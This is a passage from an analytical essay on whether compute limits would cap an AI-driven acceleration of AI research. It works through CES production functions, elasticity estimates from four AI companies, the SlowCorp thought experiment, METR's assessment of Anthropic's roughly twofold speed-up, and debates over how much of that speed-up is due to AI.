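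When r = 0, the elasticity is 1. The formula then contains a division by zero, but as r approaches 0 it approaches Y = K^a × L^(1 − a), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. Greenblatt's formula for software progress has this form. Under a Cobb-Douglas formula, more labour always helps, though each addition helps less than the last.

A negative r puts a ceiling on progress. As L grows, L^r shrinks towards zero, so Y can never exceed a^(1/r) × K. With a = 0.5 and r = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's pace. The table holds compute at today's level (K = 1), sets a = 0.5 and increases only labour.

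| Research labour | Pace if r = 0 | Pace if r = −0.2 | Pace if r = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.41x | 1.40x | 1.38x |
| 10x | 3.2x | 2.8x | 2.4x |
| 100x | 10x | 6.0x | 3.9x |
| 1,000x | 32x | 10x | 4.9x |
| 100,000x | 316x | 20x | 5.5x |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32x | 5.7x |

With twice the labour, the three cases are too close to tell apart in a real company. Even with ten times the labour, other things that affect research could easily hide the difference between a 3.2x and a 2.4x speed-up. With a thousand times the labour, the most favourable case is more than six times as fast as the least favourable. A company in the early stages of automation could therefore see a considerable speed-up and learn very little about whether it will later reach a limit.

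The ceiling is quite sensitive to a, the weight on compute, although Davidson treats it as less important than r and keeps it at 0.5. With r = −0.2, the ceiling is about 6x if a is 0.7 and about 410x if a is 0.3. Any estimate of the maximum speed of AI research therefore depends on guesses about both a and r.

Davidson has heard of economic estimates of r from −1.2 to −0.15, which with a = 0.5 give ceilings from about 2x to about 100x. One well-known study found an elasticity of about 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which corresponds to an r of about −0.4. Researchers at Epoch AI used that estimate to argue that an explosion would end before software became ten times more efficient, but they said they knew of no good estimate for AI research itself.

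### What the record of four companies can tell

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to supply one. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with the longest series running from 2014 to 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and how the companies responded should reveal the elasticity. If the relative price of compute halves, a company doubles its compute per researcher when the elasticity is 1 and keeps it the same when the elasticity is 0.

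As compute became cheaper relative to researchers, the companies increased their compute per researcher by a much larger factor than the price fell. Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that halving the relative price of compute leads to about six times as much compute per researcher. If this estimate is right, compute and researchers are strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion.

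Their other model counts experiments instead of compute. As frontier runs get larger, a useful test may have to get larger too. The number of near-frontier experiments that a company can run is then

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

where x allows for learning from smaller runs. If a test at one thousandth of the full size is good enough, x is 1,000. Each such experiment has become more expensive over the years, because frontier runs have grown faster than compute has become cheaper, yet companies kept paying for them. With this change the estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is within the margin of error of zero. At zero, extra labour brings no extra progress at all unless near-frontier experiments increase with it.

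The difference matters because of how Whitfill and Wu model an explosion. They assume that agents can fully replace human researchers, that the stock of chips stays fixed, and that algorithms improve according to

rate of change of A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms, F is the research effort that the production function gives, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ is above 1 if each proportional improvement makes the next one easier and below 1 if it makes the next one harder. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for the waste when many researchers work in parallel. Better algorithms let the same chips run more agents, which raises F.

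| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − a)λ > 1 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |

With invented values of φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and a = 0.5, progress explodes if labour and compute are substitutes, because φ + λ is 1.2, above the threshold of 1. It doesn't explode in the Cobb-Douglas case, where φ + aλ is 0.85. If labour and compute are complements, only φ counts, and 0.5 is well below 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

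Neither estimate is robust enough to settle the question. When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently, the first model's elasticity drops from 2.58 to 0.89, a change from strong substitutes to mild complements. When they use only data from 2020 onward, the elasticity is 1.49, with a margin of error that includes values below 1. The second model's elasticity is low in every variation.

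That consistency is weaker evidence than it appears, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant by assumption, and training compute appears on both sides of the equation they fit. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The one-third figure also fits poorly with evidence that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, although companies may define "training" differently.

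There are some grounds for preferring each model. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should leave its estimate unchanged, and instead the estimate falls sharply. A clean test would need a period in which compute became cheaper while frontier runs stayed the same size. No such period exists, because the companies used cheaper compute to build larger models. The 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, therefore can't separate the effect of cheaper compute from the effect of larger runs.

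### Davidson's replies and the sceptic's answers

Davidson wrote before these estimates appeared and mainly criticized borrowing r from other industries. He accepted that the inputs may be complements, but argued that r is closer to zero in AI research than in a factory.

Most estimates of r measure what happens within a year or so, and those that cover longer periods tend to be higher. Over many decades, Cobb-Douglas describes the economy fairly well. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because an influx of workers is of limited use at first, when there aren't enough machines for them, but people later invent production methods that suit the new ratio of workers to machines. Davidson thinks fast-thinking agents could reorganise AI research in this way within days or weeks, while people would need years.

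A sceptic can answer that the reorganisation would also take experiments. For example, a company has to compare small tests with large ones to learn which small tests are reliable. New production methods in the wider economy also tend to come with new machines, whereas the stock of chips in this scenario is fixed. Davidson offers a limiting case in which agents do the arithmetic of a neural network in their heads instead of running the experiment. This shows that labour can replace compute in principle, but in practice the agents run on chips and would need vastly more of them than the experiment would.

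The available estimates also come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The three curves in the table above hardly differ at a twofold change, so a small measurement error would lead to a huge error in the ceiling. This is a good reason to distrust the figure of 5.7x, but not to conclude that there is no ceiling.

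Economists have measured the effect of more workers, but agents could also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its typical one.

Eight guesses are weak evidence, and a star researcher may look so productive partly because managers give stars more compute. Within the formula, cleverness counts as more L, and no amount of L gets past the ceiling. Cleverness raises the ceiling only if it lets a researcher learn more from each experiment, which has the same effect as more compute. If better design and analysis doubled what the company learned from every run, a ceiling of 5.7x would become 11.3x. The careful tuning of small models by Lourie and colleagues suggests that such gains are real, though nobody knows how large they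 could be.

### Whether experiments get cheaper as well

The strongest reply to the sceptic's formula concerns the meaning of K. A company needs compute because it needs experiments. When better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. The same advances may also halve the compute needed to run agents. If so, both inputs double, and so does Y, whatever the value of r. If this continued, the ceiling would keep rising as the software improved, and the condition for an explosion in Whitfill and Wu's first model would become φ + λ > 1 even for complements.

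A sceptic can still argue that compute would limit near-frontier experiments. Suppose a company has as much compute for experiments as one frontier run uses, and a test must use 1% of that amount to be informative. The company can run 100 tests. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, each test trains a better model, but so does the frontier run, so an informative test still needs 1% of the compute and the company can still run only 100.

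Davidson answers that researchers may learn to extrapolate from experiments at smaller and smaller fractions of frontier scale. Davidson also argues that if near-frontier experiments were the limit, progress should already have slowed. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress has not visibly slowed.

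The sceptic can reply that some methods can't be tested on small models at all. Nobody could have developed reasoning training on models the size of GPT-2, for example, and future methods may also need the abilities of future models. This is a better reply than saying that the number of researchers grew in the meantime and made up for the missing experiments, because that would mean labour had replaced experiments to a considerable extent, which the sceptic denies.

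A company could also stop enlarging its frontier run and have its agents work on a run 1,000 times smaller than its chips allow, so that each test near that size would use little of its compute. The company would give up a factor of 1,000 in training compute, which would take three years to recover if efficiency improved 10x a year, or 18 months at 100x a year. It would also lose any gains that depend on scale. These losses would be large at today's pace, but they might be acceptable if the company's agents made progress several times faster at the smaller size.

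### Low ceilings and alternative routes

Davidson also finds any ceiling on the speed-up below 10x implausible, and one below 30x somewhat implausible. With r = −0.4, a company that received trillions of superintelligent researchers tomorrow would progress less than six times as fast as today. He bases his view on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, such as optimising every piece of software, running smaller experiments, designing each one better and stopping failing ones early. A washing machine factory would gain much less from optimising every part of its process, and it has no equivalent of running smaller experiments.

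The sceptic can accept a low ceiling, which Davidson considers a position worth exploring. Nobody has ever worked with unlimited labour, so intuitions about it deserve little weight. Still, a ceiling below 6x looks low. The evidence on tuning and early stopping makes it plausible that some improvements would each double what a company learns per chip. Four such doublings would give 16x if they were independent, but they would overlap, so the true figure would be smaller.

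His last reply is that a company may have several routes to better AI and needs only one of them to stay open, whereas the formula describes a process that is only as fast as its slowest input. The company can extrapolate from small runs, write better software around a finished model, or have models generate their own training data.

Suppose half of a company's work needs a lot of compute and half needs almost none, and agents make the second half 100 times faster. If every improvement requires both halves, the company finishes improvements about twice as fast. If each half produces improvements on its own, total progress is about 50 times as fast. Barnett's finding that roughly half of past innovations needed little compute supports the second case, but those innovations still had to go through larger tests before anyone used them in a frontier run. Ideas that need little compute would also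 run out much sooner at 100 times the pace.

Davidson concludes that r most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He thinks the difference within that range matters only after research labour has grown about 100,000-fold, although the table already shows a threefold gap at 1,000-fold. He puts the chance of an explosion despite compute limits at 10% to 40%. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. An increase of 100,000-fold would take five years at an ordinary rate of 10x a year.

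Even if r = 0, the Cobb-Douglas case, automating AI research might not cause an explosion. Davidson thinks the returns to research would be comfortably high enough for one, but Epoch AI's researchers are less sure. They estimated that about two thirds of research spending goes on compute, which under Cobb-Douglas cuts the returns to labour alone to a third of the returns to labour and compute together. All their central estimates then fall below the threshold for an explosion. The two sides therefore disagree about more than r, and here too, whether an explosion happens depends on whether experiments need less compute as algorithms improve.

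### A company with too little labour

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment instead of the formula. They ask readers to imagine three companies that use the same total compute but have very different amounts of labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
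| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Typical of a leading AI company | Mixed, with some of the best | All among the world's best |
| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company with agents that think 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time in a calendar year. SlowCorp is NormalCorp with people who are 50 times slower.

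Most people expect SlowCorp to do badly. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its own time to match SlowCorp's entire output. He argues that if losing that much labour slows a company at least tenfold, gaining at least as much should speed it up by a similar factor. His best guess for AutomatedCorp is a speedup of about 20x. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to be much slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp to be only slightly faster, has to explain why extra labour would stop helping much at just today's level.

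One explanation is the shape of the production function. In the Cobb-Douglas case with a = 0.5, a hundredfold cut in labour makes progress 10 times slower and a hundredfold increase makes it 10 times faster. With r = −0.4, which makes the inputs complements, the cut makes progress 26 times slower but the increase makes it only 3.9 times faster. A sceptic who thinks the inputs are complements can therefore consistently believe that losing labour would slow progress greatly and that adding labour would speed it up much less. If NormalCorp has balanced its spending on chips and staff, as a sensible company would, it is already near the point where adding only one of them does little.

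Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate this objection and compare it to growing wheat. A farm would grow far less wheat with 100 times less water, but hardly any more with 100 times more. They doubt that the useful range of compute for AI research is so narrow, because the compute available has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and adding more has remained useful. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. Human researchers would be to these aliens what automated researchers would be to us, and the aliens could use the same argument to conclude that human speed would help little.

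Critics of the comparison object that SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s for each researcher, and that today's research methods make no sense at that ratio. If labour had always been that scarce, companies would have automated their tuning and built training systems that finished in a day. Nobody has a reliable intuition about how fast such an industry would progress. Compute has also grown gradually enough since 2012 for researchers to adapt, and a sceptic who cares about near-frontier experiments will say that the number of those has hardly grown.

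Another criticism is that people picture SlowCorp failing for the wrong reasons. A normal pretraining run takes longer than a week, so SlowCorp could not complete one. Greenblatt asks readers to ignore such limits, but that is hard when judging by intuition. He accounts more carefully for crowding, giving AutomatedCorp 50 times as many staff as NormalCorp but cutting SlowCorp's staff only to a fifth of NormalCorp's. One critic still thought that 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and preferred 10x to 20x.

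The thought experiment is useful against anyone who assumes without argument that today's laboratories have all the labour they can use. Readers can't use it to determine r, because the guess about AutomatedCorp already depends on a view about r.

### Limits other than chips

Some sceptics put less weight on compute. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, early 2026) that models will become central to their own development, but friction will keep progress closer to linear than explosive. He thinks agents are good at improving a single number, such as the error on a test set, whereas leading researchers have to make many ideas work together without making anything else worse. He says the last 1% to 3% of performance accounts for more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training.

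Lambert also expects diminishing returns from adding agents. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four of them, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and copies of the same model tend to propose similar solutions. He illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share s of a job has to happen in sequence and n workers divide the rest, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

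With s at 10%, ten agents make the job 5.3 times faster, a thousand make it 9.9 times faster, and no number of agents can make it more than 10 times faster. This is the same production function with r = −1 and a = s. The scarce input is now whatever has to happen in order, which Interconnects identifies as the intuition of the best few researchers and the time that experiments take.

Lambert argues that company politics will limit how much compute agents get. Current agents make local improvements using less than $1 million of resources a day. People will continue to decide who gets research compute worth billions of dollars, and are unlikely to hand it all to agents to run experiments from start to finish. He considers this a minor drag on ordinary progress but an important obstacle to a sudden explosion. Unlike a shortage of chips, this limit is one that managers could remove if they came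 to trust their agents enough.

By October his emphasis had shifted slightly. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agrees that models will be superhuman at engineering large GPU systems within a few years and that this will make experiments far easier, but he doubts that it will make the models dramatically different in nature. If he is right, good ideas will become scarcer relative to the ability to carry them out, and existing ideas would reach leading models sooner even if new ones came no faster.

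In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Naam (2026) tries to measure the whole loop instead of a single input. He estimates that the loop would need to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If a loop of strength 1 just sustains itself, today's loop has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. In a simple feedback calculation, each improvement would lead to another 10% to 20% as large, and all the later rounds together would add only 11% to 25% to the first. Naam still expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. He attributes the loop's weakness to rising resource needs and to ideas getting harder to find. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) also doubts that huge numbers of agents working in parallel would change this.

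His chart of the loop's strength draws on a model from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Two of the economists behind that model, including Whitfill, are more cautious about what it can support. In a note for METR (2026), they call its parameter values very loose and a first draft. They list limits on data, training compute, compute for running models, and experiments as reasons an acceleration might fizzle out. They don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they can't rule out a rapid acceleration that lasts. Naam wrote in September that he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. Two months later, OpenAI published the record in which pretraining loss began to fall seven times faster.

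Time can limit the loop even where chips don't. Epoch AI points out that the conventional model estimates the strength of the loop from a period when research inputs grew slowly enough for people to learn how to use them together. If agents multiplied those inputs suddenly, the ability to divide research into parallel parts could matter much more than it has before. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that capability can't grow towards infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once round the loop, falls rapidly towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without that. So a company whose frontier training runs never took less than a few weeks might see years of accelerating progress, but not the vertical curve that some models produce.

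The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects much more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts that AI systems will be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks automated research will then fit so much progress into one year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030. He reasons partly from AI's recent advances in fields where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics. The comparison with mathematics is weakest on compute, because checking a proof takes very little compute and testing a training method can take thousands of chips. It works better for the many efficiency improvements that need only a short test.

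### How an experiment could measure the limit

Epoch AI's researchers think existing data and theory have already added most of what they can to the debate, and that direct experiments would now add more. They propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much each one discovers. They would also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measure how much of recent progress came from better data and how much from better algorithms.

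Randomly assigned compute budgets would avoid the main weakness of Whitfill and Wu's data, since compute would change while the size of frontier runs and everything else stayed the same. The budgets would have to differ greatly to distinguish r = 0 from r = −0.4. If a team keeps its staff but gets a tenth of its usual compute, the production function with a = 0.5 gives 32% of the usual progress for r = 0 and 24% for r = −0.4, and chance variation in the results could easily hide that difference. With one hundredth of the compute, the figures are 10% and 3.9%.

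Research agents make such an experiment more practical than it was when Epoch AI proposed it. No two human teams are alike, and few researchers would agree to work for a year with 1% of their usual chips. A company could start hundreds of identical agents on the same problem with different amounts of compute and compare the average results. It could also vary the number of agents. Measuring the effect near the frontier would still require chips that only the largest companies have, and every large run would use compute that they could otherwise use for their next model.

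## What has been measured inside AI companies

No company has published an experiment that randomly assigns compute to research agents, so outsiders have to rely on measurements of how fast whole companies are improving their models. The most detailed of these measurements covers Anthropic.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but received free tokens. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

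The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. An unreleased model enters the record on the day most employees could use it. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At the newer rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously would have in two. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous commentator, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which would make the earlier one about 15.

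The confidence interval covers chance variation under one method of analysis. Across other reasonable methods, the estimate ranges from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. This kind of index estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so adding other companies' models can change the trend for Anthropic's. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR's overall estimate is "around twice", though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

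The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit quite well with a jump at Mythos, Anthropic's larger line of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If so, part of the year's gain came from one unusually good model and would not recur every year.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a part in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 gain. nostalgebraist's rival explanation is that reasoning training reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. OpenAI's capability scores support this explanation because they show only one acceleration, in 2024, whereas one might expect a second if agents were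 already speeding up research everywhere.

Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have come closest to measuring the effect of new ideas. The published figures cover only well-specified tasks, and models already score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, so a better model could score only slightly higher.

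Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In August, the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just under 2 and judged it more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but says they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These findings are not fully independent confirmation, since both organisations worked from Anthropic's data, but they make it less likely that METR's result is an artefact of one graph.

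### Bottlenecks in the coming year

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) gives limits on computing power and data as examples of bottlenecks METR did not find. Mowshowitz adds that METR also saw no strongly diminishing returns, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

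This is evidence that a shortage of experiment compute was not already holding Anthropic back in 2026. It is weaker evidence about a company with a fixed supply of chips, because Anthropic's compute was growing about fourfold a year. A good year also doesn't rule out a ceiling further on. Even with ten times the labour, the speed-ups that the production function gives with and without a ceiling differ by less than METR's uncertainty about the speed-up.

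People were also still doing much of the work. METR reports that AI could not yet do major work on the central parts of model training without human help, though staff at Anthropic described "signs of life". If that changes in 2027, progress could be faster or slower than the past year suggests. Agents could remove the remaining human steps, or the company could find that agents had produced good results partly because skilled people were choosing what to run.

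### The labour behind a doubling

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Effective compute grows through both training compute and new ideas. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, new ideas have to supply the whole acceleration. Let s be the share of the old growth, on a logarithmic scale, that came from ideas. To double the total, the growth from ideas must rise by a factor of

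1 + 1/s

Ideas must now come in 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds of the earlier growth, or 3 times as fast if they supplied half. Cotra gives a range of about 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need experiment compute to find these ideas. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas relationship in which labour and experiment compute matter about equally. If compute stays on its old trend, labour must rise by the square of the acceleration in ideas, so finding ideas 2 to 3 times as fast would require 4 to 9 times as much labour.

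The squaring depends on how well labour replaces compute. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, the range becomes 3.5 to 7.4. If labour and compute are complements (r = −0.4, with equal weights), it becomes 5 to 22. So if compute is a severe limit and AI labour alone doubled Anthropic's progress, agents must already have multiplied the company's research labour by a large factor.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the company needs ever more labour to stay at the new pace. Suppose ideas used to make training 4 times more efficient each year and now arrive 2.5 times as fast. Training then becomes 32 times more efficient in a year, which is three more doublings than before. If each extra doubling raises the labour needed for further progress by 20%, the required increase in labour grows from 6.25x to about 10.8x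 by the end of the year. Cotra guesses about 10x, with a lot of uncertainty.

Ten times the labour here means it is as if every researcher had ten working days for each day that passed outside. This differs from having ten times the staff, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this serial labour acceleration. By its test, a company has 4x acceleration if it would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to lose them all and have its technical staff work four hours for every hour that passed, without tiring.

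Reports from staff don't settle whether 10x is realistic. Cotra finds that it fits informal reports from Anthropic employees of about 12x with the latest internal models. In Anthropic's March poll, which covered an earlier model, the median answer was about 4x the output. Greenblatt thought in the spring that even 4x serial acceleration was very unlikely. People judging their own productivity tend to notice the tasks that went quickly. Producing four times as much output is also a lower standard than doing everything four times as fast, including meetings and decisions.

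Thomas Kwa's estimate is lower. In a July note for METR (2026), he guessed that overall R&D would go twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Most of his apparent disagreement with Cotra arises because they are estimating when different things would double. With a labour exponent of 0.55, 3.5 times the labour makes software progress twice as fast, which matches Kwa's figure almost exactly. Cotra is asking about software and training compute combined, so if training compute doesn't speed up, software progress has to more than double for the combined rate to double.

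### How much came from experiment compute

Cotra's calculation keeps experiment compute on its old trend. Tadepalli thinks this is unrealistic, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. In the reply of 28 November, Tadepalli concludes that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than 50%.

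Greenblatt's formula, software progress ∝ L^0.55 × E^0.45, leads to a figure of that size. Say that AI multiplies research labour by u, and that experiment compute rises to u^k times its old trend. Progress then speeds up by

u^0.55 × u^(0.45k)

Measured in logarithms, so that the two contributions add up, labour's share is

0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45k)

If compute grows in proportion to labour, k is 1 and labour's share is 55%. AI labour then accounts for 44%, which is 55% of METR's 80%. The table shows how this result changes with how much compute grows in response to labour.

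| Response of experiment compute | Compute above trend if labour rises 4x | Labour's share of the joint effect | AI labour's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | 1x | 100% | 80% |
| Partial (k = 0.5) | 2x | 71% | 57% |
| Proportional (k = 1) | 4x | 55% | 44% |

Tadepalli writes that the conclusion doesn't depend on this particular equation. In the version above, where compute grows in proportion to labour, AI's share stays below 50% for any labour exponent under 0.625. The conclusion depends more on how much compute grows when labour does. With Greenblatt's exponents, it holds only if k exceeds about 0.73, so if labour rose 4x, experiment compute must have risen to at least about 2.8 times its old trend.

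The difference greatly affects estimates of how productive agents are. If labour and compute rise together, a 2x to 3x acceleration in ideas needs only 2x to 3x as much of each. Those figures are easier to reconcile with Greenblatt's doubts than Cotra's 4x to 9x are.

Would a company really expand its experiment compute in proportion? It would if extra chips always cost the same and the money was there. Let v be the value of a unit of software progress and p the price of a unit of compute. A company that wants the largest surplus adds compute until the last unit only just pays for itself:

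0.45 × v × L^0.55 × E^(−0.55) = p

Solving for E gives

E ∝ L × (v/p)^1.8

If the price of compute stays constant, the best amount of compute rises as fast as labour. But if the price rises by 30%, about as much as hourly GPU prices had risen by May 2026, the best amount is 38% lower than it would be at a constant price. With labour up 4x, compute would then rise 2.5x instead of 4x, which would bring AI's share back over half, to 52%.

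A fixed research budget weakens the argument further. Under this formula, a company with such a budget should always split it between staff and chips in the same proportions, however productive the staff become. It would buy no extra compute, and the whole 80% would stay with AI. Proportional growth requires investors or customers to pay for it, and suppliers to deliver chips sooner than contracts from several months earlier provided for.

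Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to You. Rapid growth was already part of the old trend, so only growth above that trend can explain an acceleration. The company's compute bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $4.5 billion a quarter. At 4x a year, quarterly spending would have risen about 1.7x between the middle of that half-year and the middle of the third quarter. It rose about 2.2x, if the two figures use the same definition of spending.

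Spending ran ahead of trend in 2026 by a factor of about 1.3 over those months, far less than 2.8, and higher prices may account for some of the excess. Much of the extra spending also came late in the year that METR measured, and part of it paid for serving customers. Anthropic could still have moved chips from other uses to experiments, which would not show up in total spending. Based on the public figures, Tadepalli is probably right that compute deserves some of the credit, but AI's share would be below 50% only if experiment compute rose more than anyone has shown.

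METR's finding on training compute doesn't address the objection, because experiments are a separate use of chips. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but that Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion. Outsiders could test Tadepalli's argument directly if Anthropic extended its public figures on compute allocation to include quarterly experiment compute since 2024.

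How much of the acceleration was "due to AI" also depends on whether indirect effects count. If Anthropic bought the chips because agents had made experiments more useful, then AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. The split between labour and compute still matters for forecasting, because a fourfold rise in labour would speed up software progress 4x if compute kept pace and only about 2.1x if it did not.

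### OpenAI's pretraining record

The best public data from OpenAI measure something narrower. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November, gives the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own codebase that the company kept out of training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each step. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that log-perplexity began falling about seven times faster in February 2026. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before then and 14% a year afterwards.

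This does not mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as fast, because a drop in loss can come from more training compute, better ideas, or earlier ideas that had not yet been used. METR could rule out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic because it had seen the records, but nobody outside OpenAI can do so for this series.

gw's explanation, a two-year backlog of human research that cleared with Spud, needs no help from agents. gw adds that OpenAI then scaled up into compute that had been waiting for it, and estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and the pretraining behind GPT-6.2. Outside estimates put OpenAI's largest runs at three to four months, so there was time for another full run. gw also criticises METR's analysis for leaving this explanation out, and the criticism seems fair given how well the dates fit.

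If gw is right, the record offers rare evidence of how long ideas wait to be used. Ideas that arrived evenly over two years would have waited a year on average for a successful pretraining run. An idea that just missed Spud would have reached the next pretrained model in about half a year. The change in the wait depended more on how often OpenAI could complete a good run than on how quickly its staff could think.

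Capability scores did not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR suggested a reason in a note of 5 December: models differ in how well they use additional output, such as a longer chain of thought. A model with mediocre pretraining can still score well if it makes good use of long reasoning, so a better pretrained successor may gain less on the tests than its loss would suggest. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full research papers.

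On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve in response to OpenAI's. Loss falls over time at both companies. But pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so a company could make its models much more capable without changing it. OpenAI's steep curve also can't show how much of the improvement in pretraining reached users.

### Public discoveries

*Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August study by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush in METR's *Notes*, comes closer to counting ideas. It used public records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, and found a clear acceleration in cybersecurity, a weaker one in mathematics and nothing dramatic in optimisations. The mathematics result is probably out of date, since AI has made a lot of progress there since August.

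Optimisations matter most here because they include improvements that make training cheaper. The lack of a dramatic change is compatible with what METR later found at Anthropic. Even without secrecy, a doubling in the rate of optimisations would be hard to detect in a short list. If a field normally produces five notable optimisations in half a year, a count of seven would be unsurprising whether or not the rate had doubled. Seven or more would occur about 24% of the time at the old rate, and seven or fewer would occur about 22% of the time if the true rate had doubled to ten.

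The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, is a more useful public record for this purpose. Contributors publish dated improvements, and in an April 2026 note METR separated those made by people from those made by agents. The record shows when an improvement worked on a small model, but not whether or when a company used it in a large one.

### From overall pace to the delay for one idea

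All these figures measure the pace of progress, and the same pace can come from very different delays. Return to the simple model with n useful ideas a year and a delay of D years. While D is falling,

ideas reaching the leading model per year = n × (1 + yearly fall in D)

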